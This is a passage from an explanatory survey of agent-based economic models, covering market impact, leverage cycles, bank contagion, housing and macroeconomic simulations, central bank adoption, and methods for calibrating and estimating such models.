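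Tóth and colleagues used a latent order book, which contains the visible orders and those that people intend to place if the price gets close enough. They argued that the visible book is not enough because traders have little reason to reveal their plans early. The shares on offer at the best price are typically about a thousandth of a day's trading volume. As the price moves, trades use up the intended orders it reaches, so few are left near the current price and more have accumulated further away. Tóth and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild conditions, if the price follows a random walk and trading continues at a finite rate, the volume of latent orders near the current price must increase linearly with distance from it.

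Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2014), in *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*, worked out how the price moves during and after a metaorder. In their model, traders revise their intended prices, cancel their plans, form new ones, or trade when a buyer's price meets a seller's. Averaging over many traders gives an equation like the one for two chemicals that spread towards each other and react where they meet. The meeting point corresponds to the price. An earlier model of this type had the same problem with reversals as random order flow. Donier and colleagues dealt with it by letting news shift all traders' intended prices together.

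In their model, the price rises with the square root of time while the fund buys, then falls back. If the fund trades slowly, 41% of the price impact remains once it has stopped for as long as it spent buying, and 27% remains after three times as long. They also proved that nobody in the model can profit, on average, just by pushing the price up and then selling. A bank using a model without this property might conclude that it could make unlimited money.

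### An explanation in doubt

More recent work makes it look premature to say, as Axtell and Farmer do, that a series of increasingly realistic agent-based models has explained the square-root impact law. In the latent-book theory, a fund's trading speed affects how far it moves the price unless it trades fast compared with the rest of the market. If two funds buy the same number of shares, one at 1% of market volume and the other at 0.1%, both are slow enough that the theory implies the faster fund moves the price about 3.2 times as far. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, write that such a gap would be impossible to miss in real data and is not there.

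The theory could still hold if only slow traders' orders counted as the rest of the market, since fast traders soon reverse their positions and cannot absorb a large purchase for long. This would require slow orders to make up only about one three-hundredth of total volume, but Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, found that they make up roughly half of it in Tokyo. They also shuffled the traders' identities to create artificial metaorders, which followed the same law. This suggests that the law doesn't depend on other traders guessing what a particular buyer knows.

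Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, proposes a simpler explanation. If prices are unpredictable both with and without a given trader's orders, that trader's effect on the price must also build up like a random walk, and the typical size of a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud and colleagues object that a random walk is as likely to go down as up, while a purchase raises the price on average. For the random-walk argument to explain this average rise, market participants would need some idea of when the purchase began, but orders are anonymous. They add that the argument seems to imply that an isolated metaorder would not follow the square-root law, contrary to the data they know of.

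Bonart, Bouchaud and Mastromatteo helped write the 2014 theory, so their doubts about it should be taken seriously. The law is about as well established as any result in empirical finance, and a linear order book would produce it, but nobody has yet shown that this is why real markets follow it.

### Leverage and forced selling

Funds that trade with borrowed money sometimes have to sell. Leverage is the value of a fund's assets divided by its own capital. Suppose a fund has 20 of its own and borrows 80 to buy shares worth 100. Its leverage is 5, which is the most its lender allows.

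| | Assets | Debt | Own capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Share price falls 5% | 95 | 80 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Fund sells 20 and repays debt | 75 | 60 | 15 | 5.0 |
| Its selling lowers the price by 2% | 73.5 | 60 | 13.5 | 5.4 |

A 5% fall forces the fund to sell about a fifth of its shares. If its own selling then lowers the price by another 2%, it has to sell 6 more shares. Other funds that hold the same shares also lose money and may have to sell, even if their managers think the shares are cheap.

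In *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009), funds buy a share when it is underpriced, and other investors trade more or less at random. *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) reports that returns follow a normal distribution if funds cannot borrow. Funds that borrow but stay below their borrowing limit make the market calmer, because they buy when prices fall. Once they reach the limit, they have to sell when prices fall, and extreme losses become much more common. Extreme gains do not increase in the same way, since the funds never bet against the share. In good times, investors move their money to the funds that borrow most, because those funds earn most, which brings the market closer to the limit.

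Most models of the 1990s had needed trend followers or herds to produce fat tails. Here fat tails arise from the combination of funds that trade sensibly and banks that lend prudently. The model's explanation of clustered volatility is less secure. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) simulates another market, in which higher leverage again produces fatter tails when traders pay little attention to fundamental value. But volatility clusters even without leverage, and raising leverage hardly changes the clustering. Weakening the traders' attachment to fundamental value does increase it. Leverage is therefore a more convincing explanation of crashes than of long turbulent periods.

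### A ten-year cycle from a safety rule

Many banks set their leverage using Value at Risk, an estimate of how much they could lose in bad conditions. The estimate is low when markets are calm, so banks can borrow more. Suppose a rule allows a leverage of 5 when daily volatility is 2% and 10 when it is 1%. In a calm market, a bank with capital of 20 can hold assets of 200. A 5% fall then halves its capital to 10 and leaves assets of 190. If volatility also returns to 2%, the bank can hold assets of only 50, so it has to sell 140, compared with 20 for the fund with a fixed limit of 5.

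Axtell and Farmer describe a model by Christoph Aymanns and co-authors (2016) that turns this into a cycle. It has two agents, a bank that uses Value at Risk and a fund that doesn't borrow and buys when the risky asset is cheap. While volatility is low, the bank keeps borrowing and buying, which pushes up the price. Eventually its leverage is so high that a small fall in the price makes it sell, which causes a larger fall and more selling. After the crash, volatility subsides and the bank starts to borrow again. The cycle occurs without outside shocks and, with parameters chosen in advance from other evidence, lasts about ten years, which fits the run-up to the 2008 crisis reasonably well.

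Matching one crisis is weak evidence for the model, and the cycle is sensitive to the parameters. As the bank becomes larger or borrows more aggressively, the cycle appears suddenly at full size, so someone who set the parameters slightly wrong could conclude that there was no danger. The policy lesson is probably more robust, since making leverage respond less to volatility reduces or removes the cycle. Sebastian Poledna and co-authors (2014) reached a similar conclusion by extending Thurner and colleagues' model. They found that when leverage is high, a fixed limit works better than Value at Risk, which the international banking rules known as Basel II had recommended.

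### How failures spread between banks

Banks also endanger one another directly by lending to each other. A bank that fails defaults on its debts to other banks and stops lending to them, and either can cause them to fail. Choi and Choi give the condition for a cascade as *qk* > 1, where *k* is the average number of banks exposed to each bank and *q* is the chance that one of them fails as a result. If *k* is eight and *q* is 10%, one failure causes 0.8 more on average, those cause 0.64, and so on, for a total of about five including the first. If *q* is 15%, each failure causes 1.2 more on average, and the cascade can spread through the whole system. A small change in banks' capital, which affects *q*, can therefore greatly change how far failures spread.

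Banks that don't lend to each other can still be linked by owning the same assets. Suppose two banks each have capital worth 10% of their assets. If each holds a different asset and one asset loses 24%, one bank fails and the other is unharmed. If both split their money equally between the two assets, each loses 12% and both fail. But if the asset loses only 12%, both banks survive if they have split their money, whereas one fails if they haven't. Diversification protects banks from moderate losses but makes them more likely to fail together in a severe one. Forced selling makes this worse because each bank's sales lower the value of what the other holds, and losses keep growing if each round of sales causes a bigger one.

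Poledna and Stefan Thurner (2016) used an agent-based model to test a tax on financial transactions that rises with the risk each adds to the whole system. Axtell and Farmer report that the simulated banks changed whom they dealt with, and systemic risk almost disappeared without side effects. A tax at the same rate on all transactions did little to reduce the risk and made trading much harder. The comparison is a good argument for taxing risk rather than volume, but the finding of no side effects covers only those the model could represent. To set such a tax, a real regulator would also need to know who owes what to whom.

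Central banks are unusually well placed to know this because they can see the balance sheets of important institutions. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England have used this access to build agent-based models that can simulate every systemically important European financial institution. In an ordinary stress test, each bank has to show that it could survive a given shock. These models can also include the losses that banks would then inflict on one another. Axtell and Farmer saw them as part of a move from illustrating mechanisms to producing numbers that regulators could use.

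### A housing bubble, house by house

Households borrow more, relative to their own money, than many funds do. A family that buys a house with a 10% deposit has a leverage of 10, though it doesn't usually have to sell when prices fall, as long as it keeps up its payments. To study how such families produce a bubble, Axtell, Farmer, John Geanakoplos, Peter Howitt and several students simulated the housing market of the Washington, D.C. area from about 2000 to 2010.

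Data on the stock of houses came from county records, data on mortgages from the data company CoreLogic, data on sales from the local listing service that estate agents use, and data on households from other sources. Each simulated household follows understandable rules for buying and selling, applying for a mortgage, refinancing and paying taxes. In principle, the program can simulate one household for every real one.

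The model reproduced the rise and fall in prices. It also did reasonably well on the number of homes for sale, how long they took to sell, the gap between asking and selling prices, and the size of new mortgages relative to house values. These measures were hard to match because they changed a great deal. Homes sold faster and faster during the boom, then stayed on the market much longer when it ended. The model did not match the share of households that owned their homes, almost certainly because the team had little data on renting.

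Matching several series is better evidence than matching prices alone, since a model with wrong rules is less likely to match them all. But the team calibrated the model to a bubble that had already burst, so the match does not show that the model would have given a warning in 2005. Researchers at Oxford and the Bank of England later built a version for London, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee saw the results while considering changes to lending requirements. Other groups have since built similar models for Sydney, Italy and Hungary.

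## Models of whole economies after the 2008 crisis

A model of the housing market or of lending between banks covers only part of an economy. In the crisis of 2007 to 2009, losses on American mortgages weakened banks, the banks lent less to firms, and the firms laid off workers, who then spent less. Economists needed households, firms and banks in one model to simulate all of this.

### Calls for a different kind of model

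In *The economy needs agent-based modelling*, Farmer and Foley (2009) argued that governments were fighting the crisis with two kinds of model, both fatally flawed. Statistical models forecast well a few quarters ahead while conditions stay much the same, but fail when conditions change a lot. DSGE models could not represent the crisis because they left out banks and sub-prime mortgages, which would have made the mathematics too hard. Farmer and Foley wanted an agent-based model of the whole economy, and thought a few million dollars would pay for a serious start. They conceded that modellers still chose many behavioural rules by guesswork.

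Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, made a similar complaint in his 2010 speech *Reflections on the nature of monetary policy non-standard measures and finance theory*. He said that policymakers "felt abandoned by conventional tools" and had relied on judgement and on studies of past crises. Trichet wanted to keep DSGE models but add others, including agent-based ones. Delli Gatti, Gaffeo and Gallegati (2009), in *Complex agent-based macroeconomics*, wanted to replace the DSGE approach altogether.

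### One period in "Schumpeter meeting Keynes"

One of the best-known models of this period is in *Schumpeter meeting Keynes* (Dosi, Fagiolo and Roventini, 2010). Joseph Schumpeter thought that growth comes from firms that innovate and displace their rivals, and John Maynard Keynes that weak spending can keep an economy in a slump. The model has 50 firms that make machines and 200 that use machines and labour to make a consumption good. There are also workers, and a government that collects taxes and pays unemployment benefit. Each period goes as follows:

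1. Machine makers spend 4% of their last sales on research, normally half on inventing and half on copying rivals. A firm that spends *R* on inventing has a chance of 1 − exp(−0.3*R*) of finding a new design, which is 26% if *R* is 1 and 45% if it is 2. Random draws make the new machine up to 15% better or worse for its user, and up to 15% easier or harder to build. The firm keeps its old design if that is still the better offer.
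2. Machine makers send brochures to their customers and to a random sample of other firms. Buyers know only the machines in the brochures they receive.
3. Consumption-good firms expect last period's demand to repeat, and want stocks worth 10% of it. A firm that faced demand for 100 units and has 4 left plans to make 106. It orders more machines if it has too few for its plans, and replaces an old machine if the saving in running costs would repay the price of a new one within three periods.
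4. Firms pay for production first and machines second. When their own cash runs out they borrow at 1% interest, until their debt reaches twice their sales. Any investment they still can't afford has to wait.
5. Firms hire workers and produce. The wage rises with average productivity, and it does not fall when people are out of work. Anyone without a job receives 40% of the wage.
6. Workers spend everything they receive. Firms add a markup to their costs, and raise it after gaining market share. If all firms met their demand last period, one that charges 5% less than average increases its market share by about 5%, for example from 1% to 1.05%.
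7. Firms with almost no customers or with negative liquid assets close, and new, mostly smaller firms take their place. The machines ordered in step 3 arrive, ready for the next period.

When firms in this model economy sell less, they order fewer machines and employ fewer people. Workers then buy less, which deepens the slump. Machine makers also have less to spend on research, so a slump can also slow later growth.

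Dosi and colleagues ran the model 100 times for 600 periods. As in real business cycles, investment fluctuated more than output (5.8 times as much) and consumption less (0.84 times as much). Employment, productivity and inflation rose in booms. Deep recessions were more common than a normal distribution would imply. The simulated firms also resembled real ones in that a few were very large, differences in productivity persisted, and investment came in bursts.

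The sizes of these movements are less realistic. Output varied around its trend with a standard deviation of 8%, compared with roughly 2% in the post-war United States. Growth averaged 2.5% per period. The team isolated the cycles with settings economists normally use for quarterly data, and if each period is a quarter, growth would be more than 10% a year.

### A policy experiment

Dosi and colleagues then changed taxes and unemployment benefits together.

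| Tax rate | Benefit as a share of the wage | Growth per period | Standard deviation of output around trend | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.35% | 1.59 | 88.7% |
| 5% | 20% | 2.54% | 0.15 | 19.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 2.52% | 0.08 | 10.7% |
| 15% | 60% | 2.51% | 0.06 | 8.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 2.54% | 0.06 | 6.0% |
| 25% | 100% | 2.52% | 0.06 | 5.5% |

In the model by Dosi and colleagues, the unemployed buy nothing without benefits, and the economy collapses. Even when machine makers had richer opportunities for innovation and searched more effectively, unemployment was 79% and growth 1.1% without fiscal policy. Dosi and colleagues conclude that sustained growth needs both innovation and policies that support demand.

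The evidence that benefits affect unemployment is stronger than the evidence that they affect growth. Growth hardly changes between the second row and the last, so the case that benefits raise it depends on the first row. In that row, people without jobs have no savings and no relatives to help them, and the resulting unemployment is, by the paper's own account, utterly unrealistic. Another problem is that everyone in the last row still wants a job, even though benefits are as high as wages, because the model fixes the supply of labour.

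Axtell and Farmer accidentally left *Schumpeter Meeting Keynes* out of their 2025 survey. They added it in a corrigendum and called it seminal. The paper is widely cited, with 646 citations listed in the index EconPapers.

### Three sources of crisis

*Neoclassical influences in agent-based literature* (Brancaccio, Gallegati and Giammetti, 2021) describes three main families of agent-based macroeconomic models. The first descends from the Dosi model. The second grew out of work by Domenico Delli Gatti, Mauro Gallegati and others in Italy. The third, EURACE, began as a European research project to simulate the European economy on a large scale.

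In *A new approach to business fluctuations* (Delli Gatti, Di Guilmi and colleagues, 2003), crises come from bank credit. The model starts with 10,000 firms that finance their capital with their own money and bank loans. Each firm's selling price is partly random, and a firm goes bankrupt when its losses exceed its own money. The banks then lose part of what they lent. They can lend only a fixed multiple of their own capital, so they have to lend less. If the multiple is 12.5, a loss of 1 reduces lending by 12.5. Interest rates then rise for other firms, and some of them fail in turn.

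A few of the simulated firms are so large that their bankruptcies affect the whole economy through the banks. In one run of 1,000 periods, the economy had a depression lasting about 25 periods, although no shock had hit all firms at once. If 10,000 firms were equally large and independent, and the output of each varied by 10%, total output would vary by only 0.1%, because most of the gains and losses would cancel out.

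Crises in EURACE follow from the debt that firms build up in good times. In 2012 Andrea Teglio, Marco Raberto and Silvano Cincotti used it to simulate 40 years under different limits on how much banks could lend relative to their capital. Looser limits helped the economy for the first few years and harmed it later, when heavily indebted firms failed and the weakened banks rationed credit.

These differences matter for policy. Firms in the 2003 model can sell everything they make, so a government relying on it would see no reason to support spending in a recession. The 2010 Dosi model has no bank that can fail, so it cannot show why a government might rescue one. Later versions, covered in Dosi and Roventini (2017), *Micro and macro policies in the Keynes+Schumpeter evolutionary models*, fill that gap by including credit cycles and major crises.

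### Stock-flow consistency

Models with debt need careful bookkeeping. A model is stock-flow consistent if every payment one agent makes is a payment another receives, and every loan or deposit is an asset for one agent and a debt for another. Each agent's money and debts then change only through recorded transactions.

Suppose a bank lends a firm 100 to pay its workers. The firm now owes 100, and the workers have deposits of 100. If they spend 90 and save 10, the firm gets back only 90 and cannot repay the whole loan. A program with an accounting error might let the firm repay 100 while the workers keep their 10. This error would create 10 out of nothing and hide the kind of debt problem that the modeller may want to study.

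Lengnick's small economy meets the standard easily because money just passes from one agent to another, but larger models often don't. Brancaccio and colleagues cite a 2016 paper in which Alessandro Caiani and co-authors pointed out that most agent-based models were inconsistent, which probably distorted their consumption, investment and credit. In the 2010 Dosi model, for example, firms pay interest that nobody receives. In the 2003 model, bank deposits are whatever amount makes the banks' books balance, and no household decides to hold them. Many later models keep full accounts, which rules out impossible results, but their rules of behaviour can still be unrealistic.

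### Axtell's firms

All these models take firms as given. Robert Axtell has worked since the 1990s on a model in which individual workers form the firms. Workers differ in how much they value income and leisure. A firm's output rises more than in proportion to its members' total effort, which gives people a reason to work together. Members share the output equally. From time to time, each worker compares staying with joining a friend's firm or starting a new one, and chooses whichever seems best.

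A worker in a larger firm receives a smaller share of what extra effort produces. Suppose a firm with total effort *E* produces *E* + *E*², and each of its identical workers tries to maximize income multiplied by leisure, given how hard the others work.

| Workers in the firm | Share of time each spends working | Income of each | Income × leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
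| 5 | 24% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Two people are better off in one firm than apart, but ten would do better to split up. In Axtell's model, where workers differ, a firm of hard workers attracts newcomers and grows. As it fills up with people who do little, the hard workers leave and the firm shrinks or disappears. The overall distribution of firm sizes becomes stable even though individual firms keep growing and shrinking.

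The distribution of firm sizes is close to a power law in which the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size. For every 1,000 firms with at least 10 workers, about 100 have at least 100 and about 10 have at least 1,000. Axtell had found this pattern in data on American firms. By 2016 he could run the model with 120 million workers, about as many as in the American private sector, and they formed about six million firms.

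The match is impressive for a model whose workers only look after themselves. But the 2003 credit model also produces a power law, for quite different reasons, and Herbert Simon showed in 1955 that random growth combined with a steady supply of new firms could produce one too. Evidence that real workers slack off and change jobs the way Axtell's simulated workers do would better support his explanation.

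### The Lucas critique

Most economists did not take up these models. Sethi (2010) wrote that the method was unfamiliar or unappealing to most theorists in leading departments. Brancaccio and colleagues searched an academic database for "agent based" and found 29,444 articles, but only 1,043 were peer-reviewed economics papers in English from 1996 to 2019.

One objection, which Robert Lucas raised in 1976, is that a pattern of behaviour observed under one policy may disappear under another because people adapt. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Earlier Keynesian models predicted that inflation could reduce unemployment, because firms had produced more when prices rose. According to Farmer and Foley, when American policymakers tried this, firms and workers learned that higher prices did not mean they were better off, and the country had high inflation and high unemployment at the same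 time.

The critique applies to any model whose agents follow fixed rules. In the Dosi model, for example, workers keep looking for jobs when benefits equal wages, and Dosi and colleagues acknowledge that their agents never revise their rules. In defence, they report that giving firms more sophisticated forecasts did not significantly change average growth or stability. This result eases the concern about how firms forecast demand, but not about how workers would respond to benefits.

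Farmer and Foley reply that agent-based models can include learning, as Lucas wanted, without assuming that people adapt instantly and perfectly. This answers the objection in principle, but a modeller who adds learning still has to choose among many possible learning rules, which is the problem Sargent called the wilderness of bounded rationality.

### Other reasons for slow adoption

The Dosi model has about 30 parameters. Testing every combination of only three values for each would take more than 200 trillion runs. Critics suspect that a modeller with so much freedom can produce almost any result. Dosi and colleagues reply that they base their rules on evidence about real firms and require one set of parameters to match many facts about firms and the whole economy at once. They also look for policy effects that hold under reasonable changes in the parameters. DSGE models can have dozens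 of parameters too, but economists had standard methods for estimating them, and agent-based modellers were slower to develop such methods.

Steven Durlauf, an economist who had worked on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted in 2012 that this kind of research had much to offer policymakers yet, because the evidence linking its models to real economies was thin. The Dosi experiment illustrates his concern. It shows what benefits do in the simulated economy, but a finance minister would want to know the effect of raising them from, say, 50% to 60% in a real country.

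Data on individual people and firms also became easier to get. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (2022) calls this the biggest reason the method did not catch on in the field. Economists turned from building theories to measuring the effects of particular policies, and agent-based models seldom make predictions that are easy to test. The paper's author, an economist who has published agent-based models himself, was asked to referee at least 100 agent-based papers in five years as an assistant professor and was not sure that any were good. Some described their results at length but barely explained their rules. He acknowledges that editors may not have sent him the best ones.

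Mainstream economists developed their own models without a representative agent. In heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models, households differ in income and wealth, which lets economists study inequality. The models still assume equilibrium, with rational expectations and markets that clear. In 2018 Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante used one to argue that interest rates affect spending mainly through jobs and wages, and less by changing how much people want to save.

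Heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models weakened the argument that only agent-based models could represent a varied population. But households in a typical HANK model respond to prices and wages and never deal with one another directly, so the argument for using agent-based models to study interaction was unaffected. Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, think agent-based models have an advantage when a shock pushes the economy out of equilibrium, for instance when a supply chain breaks.

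Economists can use agent-based models without abandoning standard theory. Brancaccio and colleagues found that 61% of the most cited agent-based papers in economics showed the influence of mainstream ideas such as utility maximisation, though this influence declined after 2008. Dal Pont Legrand and Truc, in *Agent-Based Models*, found that the method had spread through several separate specialties without creating a unified research programme.

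### Adoption at central banks

Central banks have been more receptive. Borsos and colleagues list research from 24 of them, mostly on financial stability. The count is generous, since a bank is included if just one author works there, and network models and some stress tests also qualify. The US Federal Reserve is still not on the list.

Several central banks use these models in their policy work. Hungary's central bank has a housing model that simulates each of the country's four million households, and has used it to study mortgage limits, rising utility bills and support for families. Since 2016 the bank has also published stress tests that include a model of how losses spread between banks. The Bank of England has used its housing model as evidence on the risks from landlords who buy with mortgages.

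Fewer central banks use agent-based models to set interest rates, a use that Borsos and colleagues describe as "not yet widespread". In 2023 the Bank of Canada became the first central bank to give agent-based models a formal role in its modelling strategy, as specialist tools for questions too complex for its main model. The bank used its agent-based model of Canada, which builds on the forecasting model of Austria by Sebastian Poledna and co-authors, to study the lockdowns and the inflation that followed.

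HANK models have not become standard at central banks either. Central Banking's news page *Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE)* reports that few of the banks' main models include heterogeneous agents. For forecasting, central banks most commonly use semi-structural models, in which some equations come from theory and others are fitted to past data.

In *Agent-Based Modeling at Central Banks* (2026), the published version of the survey, Borsos, Carro and colleagues still see "substantial room for improvement". The 2025 version lists the main obstacles: large models need programmers as well as economists, tracing a result back to the rule that caused it takes a long time, and modellers often lack the data to set their parameters precisely.

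## Fitting simulated economies to data and testing them

A central bank that wants to rely on a simulated economy has to know where the model's parameters came from and how closely the model resembles the real economy. Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended. The program behind early versions of Nicolaisen and colleagues' electricity paper would have failed this check, because it used a different learning rule from the one the paper described. Calibration means choosing parameter values from outside evidence, such as a tax rate from the law. Estimation means choosing them by fitting the model's output to data, ideally with a measure of how uncertain the result is. Validation means testing whether the model matches the real system. Usage varies, and *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (Platt, 2019) uses calibration and estimation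 interchangeably.

### Four tests and three levels

Tesfatsion thinks that a modeller should ideally validate four things. The table applies her tests to the model of the Washington housing bubble.

| Test | Question | Washington housing model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Do the agents start with realistic data? | Mostly, thanks to records of houses, sales and mortgages, but with little on renting |
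| Processes | Do the agents decide as real people do? | The rules are plausible, but matching prices tests them only indirectly |
| In-sample fit | Does the output match the data used to fit the model? | Well for prices and reasonably for selling times, but not for home ownership |
| Out-of-sample forecasts | Does the output match data not used to fit the model? | Unknown, because the team fitted the model after the bubble had burst |

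Economists have long disagreed about whether the second test matters. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a model can be useful at the aggregate level even if it is wrong about how individuals behave. Herbert Simon called this "the principle of unreality". Friedman's argument is reasonable for forecasts in stable conditions but much weaker for policy experiments, because of the Lucas critique.

Axtell and Farmer describe three levels of realism, from matching rough aggregate patterns to matching data on individuals. At the lowest level, modellers sometimes invent parameter values and adjust them until the patterns appear. Axtell and Farmer avoid the word "validation", partly because economists seldom use it and partly because, when someone asks whether a model is a valid picture of a social process, "the answer is rarely yes or no".

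### Why matching stylised facts is weak evidence

Lux and Marchesi's model produces fat-tailed returns through herding, while Thurner and colleagues' model produces them through leverage. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a ban on borrowing would prevent crashes. The ban makes returns normally distributed in Thurner and colleagues' model but changes nothing in Lux and Marchesi's, where nobody borrows. The regulator therefore needs to know which mechanism is at work, but can't determine this from fat tails because both models produce them.

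Modellers call this problem equifinality, meaning that different causes lead to the same result. Platt points out that a very large number of models, with widely varying behavioural rules, reproduce similar numbers of stylised facts. Adding more facts helps only if the models' predictions about them differ. In Thurner and colleagues' model, leverage adds extreme losses but not extreme gains, so a researcher could check whether returns are more lopsided in markets where investors borrow more.

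### The cost of searching

Even with the right rules, a modeller has to find good parameter values. The obvious way is to try every combination. With ten values for each parameter, every extra parameter multiplies the work by ten. The table assumes that each combination takes one minute.

| Free parameters | Combinations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 100 | 1.7 hours |
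| 3 | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 4 | 10,000 | 7 days |
| 6 | 1 million | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 10 billion | 19,000 years |

The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. Extra computing power helps little, since a thousand computers working in parallel let the modeller add only three parameters. Random draws make the problem worse, because each combination of parameter values may need dozens of runs with different seeds.

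Axtell and Farmer note that some agent-based models, such as Schelling's, have only a few parameters, and that modellers can set many of the parameters in larger models directly from data. The search then has to cover only the remaining parameters. Platt studied a model of the British housing market that has about 100 parameters. Its builders took many of them, such as the ages of homeowners, directly from records, but they could not do this for parameters that describe how people decide.

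### The 2007 review

In *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007) reviewed how economists were dealing with these problems. In one approach, indirect calibration, the modeller picks some stylised facts, keeps only the parameter values that reproduce them, and runs policy experiments with those values. This narrows the range of parameter values, but many different ones may remain.

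In another approach, history-friendly modelling, the modeller studies one industry in detail and tries to reproduce its main events, such as the rise of a dominant computer maker. But the industry's history happened only once. If the dominant firm was lucky, a good model should produce a different winner in many of its runs, and adjusting the model until the same kind of firm always wins makes it worse.

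In a related working paper, Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta list excess parameters and counterfactuals among the unsolved problems. They also warn that data are not neutral. A model of firms, for example, may look good partly because statistical offices happen to collect the figures it explains well. Ten years later, *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) reported substantial advances.

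### Simulated moments

Modellers who wanted a formal method often turned to the method of simulated moments. A moment here is a summary statistic, such as the variance of returns. The modeller calculates several moments from real data, simulates the model with some parameter values *θ*, calculates the same moments from the output, and measures the distance

*D*(*θ*) = (*g* − *ĝ*(*θ*))′ *W* (*g* − *ĝ*(*θ*)),

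where *g* is the list of real moments, *ĝ*(*θ*) the list of simulated ones, and *W* a table of weights. A search program then looks for the *θ* with the smallest distance.

Suppose the modeller uses two moments: excess kurtosis, which measures fat tails, and the correlation between the sizes of successive returns, which measures clustered volatility. The standard errors in the table show how precisely each moment can be estimated from the data.

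| | Excess kurtosis | Correlation of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 4 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 2 | 0.05 |
| Setting A | 2 | 0.20 |
| Setting B | 4 | 0.05 |

Modellers often weight each moment by one over its squared standard error, which gives 0.25 for kurtosis and 400 for the correlation. Setting A then has a distance of 0.25 × 2² = 1 and setting B a distance of 400 × 0.15² = 9, so the modeller chooses A. With equal weights, the distances would be 4 and 0.0225, and the modeller would choose B, which has hardly any clustering. A modeller who left out the correlation would also choose B.

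Statisticians understand the method well. If the model is correct and the moments contain enough information, the estimates approach the true values as the data grow. But the choice of moments is arbitrary, and Steinbacher and colleagues regard the method's low efficiency as its major drawback, because its estimates are much less precise than those from maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For most agent-based models, however, nobody can write down a formula for that probability.

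### Two contests

In *Structural stochastic volatility in asset pricing dynamics*, Franke and Westerhoff (2012) used simulated moments to compare several explanations of why traders switch strategies. All their models have fundamentalists and trend followers, and each group's demand includes random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for trend followers and 0.75 for fundamentalists, it moves prices about two and a half times as much when trend followers make up 90% of the market as when they make up 10%. Volatility therefore clusters when the shares of the two groups change slowly.

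The models differ in what makes traders switch strategies, such as past profits or the behaviour of the majority. Franke and Westerhoff fitted each model to the same moments of stock returns, and a version with herding fitted best. This is better evidence for herding than a single model that reproduces the stylised facts, because the rival explanations were fitted to the same data. However, the models were all closely related, and none included leveraged funds.

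In 2016, Sylvain Barde compared three herding models, including Franke and Westerhoff's, with statistical formulas from the ARCH family, which contain no agents. GARCH, the best-known member of the family, produces clustered volatility with three numbers. It sets tomorrow's variance equal to a constant plus a fraction of today's variance and a fraction of today's squared return. If the constant is 0.02 and the fractions are 0.90 and 0.08, a return of −3% on a day when the variance was 1 raises the next day's variance to 0.02 + 0.90 + 0.72 = 1.64.

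Barde scored each model by the probabilities it gave to what actually happened next. The score is measured in bits per observation, and lower is better. Giving each actual outcome a probability of one half scores one bit, and one quarter scores two. Franke and Westerhoff's model came first among the three with agents, but in most cases Barde could not distinguish it from an ARCH-type formula. Anyone who only wants to describe daily returns therefore has little reason to simulate traders. Simulation has to be justified by questions that the formula cannot address, such as what a new trading rule would do.

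### Bayesian estimation

The method of simulated moments gives one best set of parameters, while Bayesian estimation gives a probability for every set, which is more useful when many sets fit almost equally well. The modeller starts with a prior, a distribution describing which parameters seem plausible before looking at the data. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability that the model with given parameters would produce the observed data.

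Modellers can use simulation in place of the unknown likelihood. Suppose a modeller thinks traders are equally likely to be slow or fast learners, and simulates the market 100 times under each assumption. If 2 of the slow runs and 8 of the fast runs come close to the real data, the probability of fast learning rises from 50% to 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. This is the simplest form of approximate Bayesian computation. The result depends on what counts as close, so the modeller has to choose how to summarise the data.

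In 2017 Jakob Grazzini, Matteo Richiardi and Mike Tsionas published an influential study of this and two other ways to approximate the likelihood. In one, the modeller draws a smooth curve through the histogram of simulated values and uses it to estimate how probable each real observation is. This requires no summary statistics, but it treats the observations as independent, so shuffling twenty years of daily returns would not change the result, even though it would destroy the clustered volatility.

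The methods are also slow. A program explores the posterior by moving from one parameter setting to another, simulating the model at each step. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*, write that this typically takes many hundreds of thousands of steps. If each simulation took a minute, 300,000 steps would take about seven months.

Particle filters, which Thomas Lux and others have applied to financial models, take the order of the data into account. They run many simulated possibilities and give more weight to those that fit each new observation. They can also estimate things nobody observes, such as the share of traders who were optimistic on a given day. But the number of possibilities needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

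### Platt's comparison

Most researchers who proposed an estimation method had not compared it with others. Platt compared methods by simulating data with known parameters and checking how closely each method recovered them. This is a cleaner test than fitting real data, for which nobody knows the true parameters.

The comparison covered simulated moments, Barde's information score, a measure by Francesco Lamperti that compares how often short patterns occur, and the Bayesian method with the smoothed histogram. The table shows the distance between the estimated and true parameters. The Bayesian method needs no search for a minimum. For the other three, the table gives the better result from two search programs.

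| Data from | Free parameters | Bayesian | Moments | Barde | Lamperti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoregression | 1 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.062 |
| ARCH-type model | 2 | 0.046 | 0.070 | 0.104 | 1.005 |
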